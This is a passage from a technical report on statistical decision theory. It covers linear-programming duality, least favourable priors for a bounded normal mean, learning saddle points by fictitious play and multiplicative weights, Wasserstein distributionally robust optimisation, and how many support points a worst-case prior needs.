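States 2 and 3 have a combined probability of at least 0.8, so t is at least 0.4. The only solution is the prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), with a Bayes risk of 0.6.

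The decision maker's program is the *dual* of this one. It has two extra variables, u and w, and is to

minimise 1 − u + 0.2w
subject to u ≤ z₁ + w, u ≤ z₂, u ≤ z₃, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1, w ≥ 0 and all zᵢ ≥ 0.

The constraints imply that the probability of a correct guess is

p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃ ≥ p₁(u − w) + p₂u + p₃u = u − p₁w ≥ u − 0.2w.

The quantity to be minimised is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss under every prior in Γ. The solution is z = (0, 1/2, 1/2) with u = w = 1/2, which gives 0.6. The two programs have the same value, so the gap is zero. We can also check the bound directly, since the guess z is wrong with probability (1 + p₁)/2, which is at most 0.6 for every prior in Γ.

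The variable w is the rate at which the value rises as the limit on the probability of state 1 rises. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.21 increases the value by 0.01w = 0.005. Once the limit reaches 1/3, the adversary can choose the uniform prior, and raising the limit further does not change the value.

When the limit is exactly 1/3, there are several worst-case decisions. The least favourable prior is uniform, and every guess of the form (1 − 2u, u, u), with u between 1/3 and 1/2, has a worst-case loss of 2/3. Which of these guesses the software returns depends on its method. The simplex method returns a corner of the solution set, here either the uniform guess or (0, 1/2, 1/2), while an interior-point method usually returns a guess between the two. To choose deliberately, the decision maker can solve a second program that keeps the worst-case loss at 2/3 and optimises another criterion.

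### Guess and verify: a normal mean in a bounded interval

Linear programming cannot be applied directly when the parameter or the data are continuous, but a good guess is sometimes enough to find a saddle point. Suppose X has the distribution N(θ, 1), the loss is squared error, and the adversary may choose any prior for θ on the interval [−m, m].

A natural guess, which the report has already used for m = 1, is that the adversary puts probability one half on each end. After observing x, the posterior probabilities of m and −m are proportional to exp(mx) and exp(−mx), so the Bayes estimate is

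δ(x) = m tanh(mx).

By symmetry, this rule has the same risk at both ends, and that risk equals the Bayes risk of the prior. The prior and the rule therefore form a saddle point exactly when the risk R(θ) is nowhere higher than at the ends.

That seems to require checking every θ, but two values are enough:

1. By an identity due to Charles Stein, R(θ) is the average over X of r(X) = 2δ′(X) − 1 + (δ(X) − X)².
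2. For this rule δ′ = m² − δ², and differentiating r gives r′(x) = 2x[1 − δ(x)/x − δ′(x) − δ(x)δ′(x)/x].
3. For positive x, both δ(x)/x and δ′(x) fall as x grows. The bracket therefore rises, towards 1, so r either rises throughout or first falls and then rises.
4. For positive θ, R′(θ) has the same sign as the integral of r′(x) exp(−x²/2) sinh(θx) over positive x. A larger θ shifts the relative weight towards large x, where r′ is positive. So R also either rises throughout or first falls and then rises.

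The highest risk on the interval is therefore at θ = 0 or at the ends. The table compares the two.

| m | Risk at θ = 0 | Risk at θ = ±m | Is the two-point prior least favourable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.199 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.450 | Yes |
| 1.057 | 0.463 | 0.463 | Yes, just |
| 1.5 | 1.216 | 0.444 | No |

Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that the Bayes rule against a two-point prior is the unique minimax estimator if the interval containing the mean is about two standard deviations wide or less. *Comparisons of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean under SEL* gives the threshold as m ≈ 1.056742, where m is half the interval's width in standard deviations.

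A simpler estimate for m = 1 is X truncated to [−1, 1]. Its risk is 0.460 at θ = ±1 but 0.516 at θ = 0, so its worst-case risk is at least 0.516, compared with the optimal 0.450.

### Adding points to the prior

When the guess fails, the certificate still gives bounds and the risk function suggests how to improve them. For m = 1.5, the two-point prior and its Bayes rule put the value between 0.444 and 1.216. The risk is highest at θ = 0, so the adversary should move some probability there. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic give the Bayes rule for a prior with probability ε on 0 and the rest split equally between −m and m:

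δ(x) = m sinh(mx) / [cosh(mx) + K], where K = exp(m²/2) ε/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.312, the risk is 0.556 at θ = 0 and at θ = ±1.5. It is lower in between, for example 0.546 at θ = 0.3 and 0.510 at θ = 0.75. The Bayes risk of the prior is also 0.556, so the upper and lower bounds are now equal.

Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic use this prior in a different game, in which the probability of 0 is fixed at ε and the adversary chooses only how to distribute the rest. The threshold for m rises with ε, from 1.057 at ε = 0 to 1.470 at ε = 0.3 and 2.284 at ε = 0.5, because the adversary cannot put more probability on 0 when the risk there is high.

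Yang and Wu (2026), in *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification*, automate the process of adding points. They need the bounded normal mean as one component of a larger estimation problem. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the weights on the current points that maximise the Bayes risk.
2. Compute the risk of the resulting Bayes rule on a fine grid, and stop if its maximum is close enough to the Bayes risk.
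3. Otherwise, add the grid point with the highest risk and return to the first step.

A grid can miss a peak between two of its points, so Yang and Wu bound how fast the risk can change. If the interval has width z and the estimates stay inside it, the risk changes by at most 2z + z²√(2/π) per unit of θ. For z = 2, this is about 7.19, so on a grid with spacing 0.001 the true maximum exceeds the largest computed risk by at most 0.0036. Numerical integration adds more error, and Yang and Wu say that without rigorous bounds on it, the reported gap is only a diagnostic.

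On any fixed set of points, the least favourable prior is unique, so only one set of weights maximises the Bayes risk. But the computed Bayes risk can be almost flat near its maximum, so several sets of weights can appear to maximise it. The algorithm then chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which makes the output reproducible.

### Learning the solution by repeated play

Another approach is to let the two players play many times and average their choices. In round t, the decision maker chooses aₜ and the adversary chooses Pₜ. After T rounds, a player's *regret* is how much better, on average, the best single choice in hindsight would have done. This differs from the regret in minimax regret.

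Let P̄ be the average of the priors, ā the average of the decisions, and L̄ the average loss over the T rounds. If the loss is not convex, ā is instead a random choice among the past decisions. Then:

1. Expected loss is linear in the prior, so the best fixed decision in hindsight would have had an average loss of H(P̄). Therefore L̄ = H(P̄) + the decision maker's regret.
2. The best fixed prior in hindsight would have given the adversary at least W(ā), because the loss of an average decision is at most the average of the losses. Therefore L̄ ≥ W(ā) − the adversary's regret.
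3. Combining the two, W(ā) − H(P̄) is at most the sum of the two regrets.

If both players use methods whose regret shrinks to zero, the gap also shrinks to zero, even if their choices from round to round never converge.

The oldest method of this kind is *fictitious play*, in which each player chooses a best reply to the average of the other's past choices. In the earlier game with three states, the decision maker starts by guessing state 2, the adversary replies after each guess, and both break ties in favour of the lower-numbered state. The adversary first chooses (0.2, 0, 0.8), so the decision maker guesses state 3. The adversary then chooses (0.2, 0.8, 0), and these two rounds then repeat forever.

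| Rounds played | Worst-case loss of the average guess | Bayes risk of the average prior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.604 | 0.596 | 0.008 |

Each round's guess has a worst-case loss of 1, and each round's prior has a Bayes risk of 0.2. Only the average guess and the average prior approach the solution. The gap between the average guess's worst-case loss and the average prior's Bayes risk is zero when the number of rounds T is even and 0.8/T when T is odd.

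Fictitious play can be slow in other games. *Multiplicative weights*, also called *hedge*, has a better general guarantee. The decision maker starts with equal weights on K decisions and, after each round, multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller for decisions that would have lost more. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the factor is suitably chosen, the decision maker's regret after T rounds is at most √(log K/(2T)). An adversary who sees the weights and chooses a best reply has no positive regret. Reaching a gap of 0.01 therefore takes at most about 5,500 rounds with three decisions and 35,000 with a thousand. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* applies this method to a statistician who randomises over finitely many rules.

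*Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* addresses larger problems, such as predicting how many new species a further sample would contain. It replaces the possible data-generating distributions with a finite grid, finds a minimax rule for priors on that grid, and then refines the grid. If the estimators have adjustable parameters, such as neural network coefficients, the paper uses gradient methods. Otherwise, it uses fictitious play, which returns a random mixture of estimators. Julia Robinson's 1951 proof that fictitious play converges required both players to have finitely many strategies, and the paper extends the result to infinite collections of estimators.

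Restricting the adversary to a grid may make the computed worst-case loss too low. A small gap on the grid therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in the original problem, unless a bound like Yang and Wu's controls the risk between grid points.

The paper's algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, and its guarantee covers every limit point of the sequence of computed estimators. If there are several Γ-minimax estimators, two runs may end with different ones, or a single run may move back and forth between them. The paper shows that in certain problems the Γ-minimax estimator is unique and the computed estimators converge to it.

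### Distributionally robust optimisation

In operations research, the game between a decision maker and an adversary who picks a distribution is called *distributionally robust optimisation*. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work mostly defined the set of priors in this way, by constraining a few averages. But very different distributions can have the same averages, so these sets include implausible distributions that plentiful data would rule out. Later work often uses all distributions close to a reference distribution, usually the distribution of past observations.

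One way to measure how close two distributions are is to turn one into the other by moving probability, and add up each amount moved times the distance it moves. The smallest possible total is the *Wasserstein distance* between them. All distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the reference distribution form a *Wasserstein ball*.

Suppose past observations were 0, 1 and 5, and the decision maker must choose a number a to predict the next observation, z. The loss is |z − a|. The adversary may choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 from the distribution that gives each past observation probability 1/3.

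Moving an outcome by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance, so the adversary can add at most 0.2 to the expected loss. The adversary can always add exactly 0.2 by moving an outcome away from a. The decision maker therefore does best to choose the median, 1, which minimises the loss on the past data and guarantees an expected loss of at most 5/3 + 0.2, or about 1.867.

| Adversary's three outcomes | Expected loss of a = 1 | Bayes decision | Bayes risk |
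|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 5 (no change) | 1.667 | 1 | 1.667 |
| 0, 1 and 5.6 | 1.867 | 1 | 1.867 |
| 0, 1.6 and 5 | 1.867 | 1.6 | 1.667 |

Moving 5 to 5.6 gives a saddle point. Moving 1 to 1.6 is an equally good reply to the decision a = 1, but a decision maker who knew about this move would announce 1.6 instead, and the adversary would gain nothing. So an adversary's best reply to a worst-case decision need not be a least favourable distribution.

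In *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in an experiment with images. Images based on the adversary's best reply to a classifier could fool only an algorithm, but those based on the adversary's equilibrium strategy could also fool people.

Shafiee and colleagues also show when finite convex programs can find both sides of the saddle point. The main requirements are:

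- The reference distribution has finitely many points.
- The cost of moving probability is convex in the destination.
- The decisions and the outcomes each form a convex set.
- The loss is the largest of finitely many functions, each convex in the decision and concave in the outcome.

The loss |z − a| qualifies because it is the larger of z − a and a − z. The variables in the adversary's program are how much probability to move, and how far, for each observation and each piece of the loss. With J observations and I pieces, the adversary therefore needs at most I × J points, which is six in the example, although three are enough. The derivation starts by expressing the adversary's problem for a fixed decision as a finite program. It then exchanges the order of moves by Sion's theorem and replaces the minimisation over decisions with its dual.

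The adversary's program always has a solution under these and some milder conditions, but the solution may involve moving an infinitely small probability infinitely far. Suppose the only past observation is 0 and the loss is max(|z − a| − 1, 0), which counts only errors larger than 1. With the same distance limit of 0.2, the adversary can put probability 0.1/n on each of n and −n. The best decision is then a = 0, with an expected loss of 0.2(n − 1)/n. This is 0.18 for n = 10 and 0.198 for n = 100, but it never reaches the value of the game, 0.2. The decision a = 0 is a worst-case decision, but no least favourable distribution exists.

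Shafiee and colleagues rule this out by assuming, among other things, that the loss grows more slowly with the outcome than the cost of moving probability. For example, the absolute error satisfies this assumption when the cost is squared distance. The assumption is not necessary, because the game with observations 0, 1 and 5 violates it and still has a least favourable distribution.

### How many points does the adversary need?

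A least favourable prior is much easier to find if we know that it puts probability on only a few points. In the trial that Joo studies under minimax regret, one point for each of the J treatments is enough, and the worst-case rule has the same expected regret at all J points. For three treatments, the search is then over nine effects and two free probabilities.

With three or more treatments, picking the one with the best average result is generally no longer optimal if some results are noisier than others, and a noisier treatment needs stronger evidence. The least favourable prior is not unique, because adding the same amount to every effect leaves regret unchanged. Joo therefore fixes one effect at zero, or makes the effects at one point add up to zero, before searching for one.

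Joo's geometric argument for the limit of J points treats a decision as a single choice of treatment probabilities, as if there were no data. A rule that responds to data has many more degrees of freedom, so this argument alone does not establish the limit. In the bounded normal problem, for example, the number of points grows with the interval. It is therefore sensible to check the regret of the computed rule over the whole parameter set, not only at the J points.

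Another way to simplify the search is to assume that the unknown quantities are independent under the prior. *The minimax value of outcome feedback in budget-constrained adaptive sampling* (Tao, 2026) gives an example in which no such *product prior* is least favourable. A surveyor wants to estimate the share p of people who would answer yes. A contact costs 1 through one channel and 2 through another, whether or not anyone responds, and the budget is 5. One channel gets a response with probability 1,999/2,000 and the other with probability 1/2,000, but the surveyor doesn't know which is which. The surveyor chooses a plan for making contacts and a rule for estimating p, and the loss is squared error.

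Tao finds a least favourable prior with ten points, which pair each of the two possible assignments of response rates with a p of 0, 1/5, 1/2, 4/5 or 1. The worst-case plan has the same expected loss, about 0.0429, for every p and both assignments.

The proof that no product prior works uses the rectangle property, by which a worst-case decision is Bayes under every least favourable prior. Consider two possible records of the survey:

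- The cheap channel fails once, and the expensive channel produces one "no" and one failure.
- The cheap channel produces one "no", and the expensive channel fails twice.

Each record contains a single answer, "no". Under a product prior, failures carry no information about p, so the Bayes estimate is the same for both. (The exception is a prior that puts all its probability on p = 1, but its Bayes risk is zero.) Tao's worst-case rule gives different estimates for the two records, so it is not Bayes under any product prior, and no product prior can be least favourable.

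A search limited to product priors would therefore never close the gap completely. Tao proves only that the shortfall is at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which leaves open whether it is large enough to matter. If the channels cost the same, however, the paper shows that a product prior is least favourable.

Tao's saddle point has no simple formula, but it has an exact certificate. Six equations determine the prior and the probability the plan uses to randomise between two ways of continuing. A computer program with exact bounds on every rounding error proves that the equations have exactly one solution in a tiny box. It then checks every action within budget in each of the 127 situations the survey can reach, and confirms that no other plan does better against the prior. The worst-case plan is not unique, because the surveyor can make the first two contacts, one through each channel, in either order.
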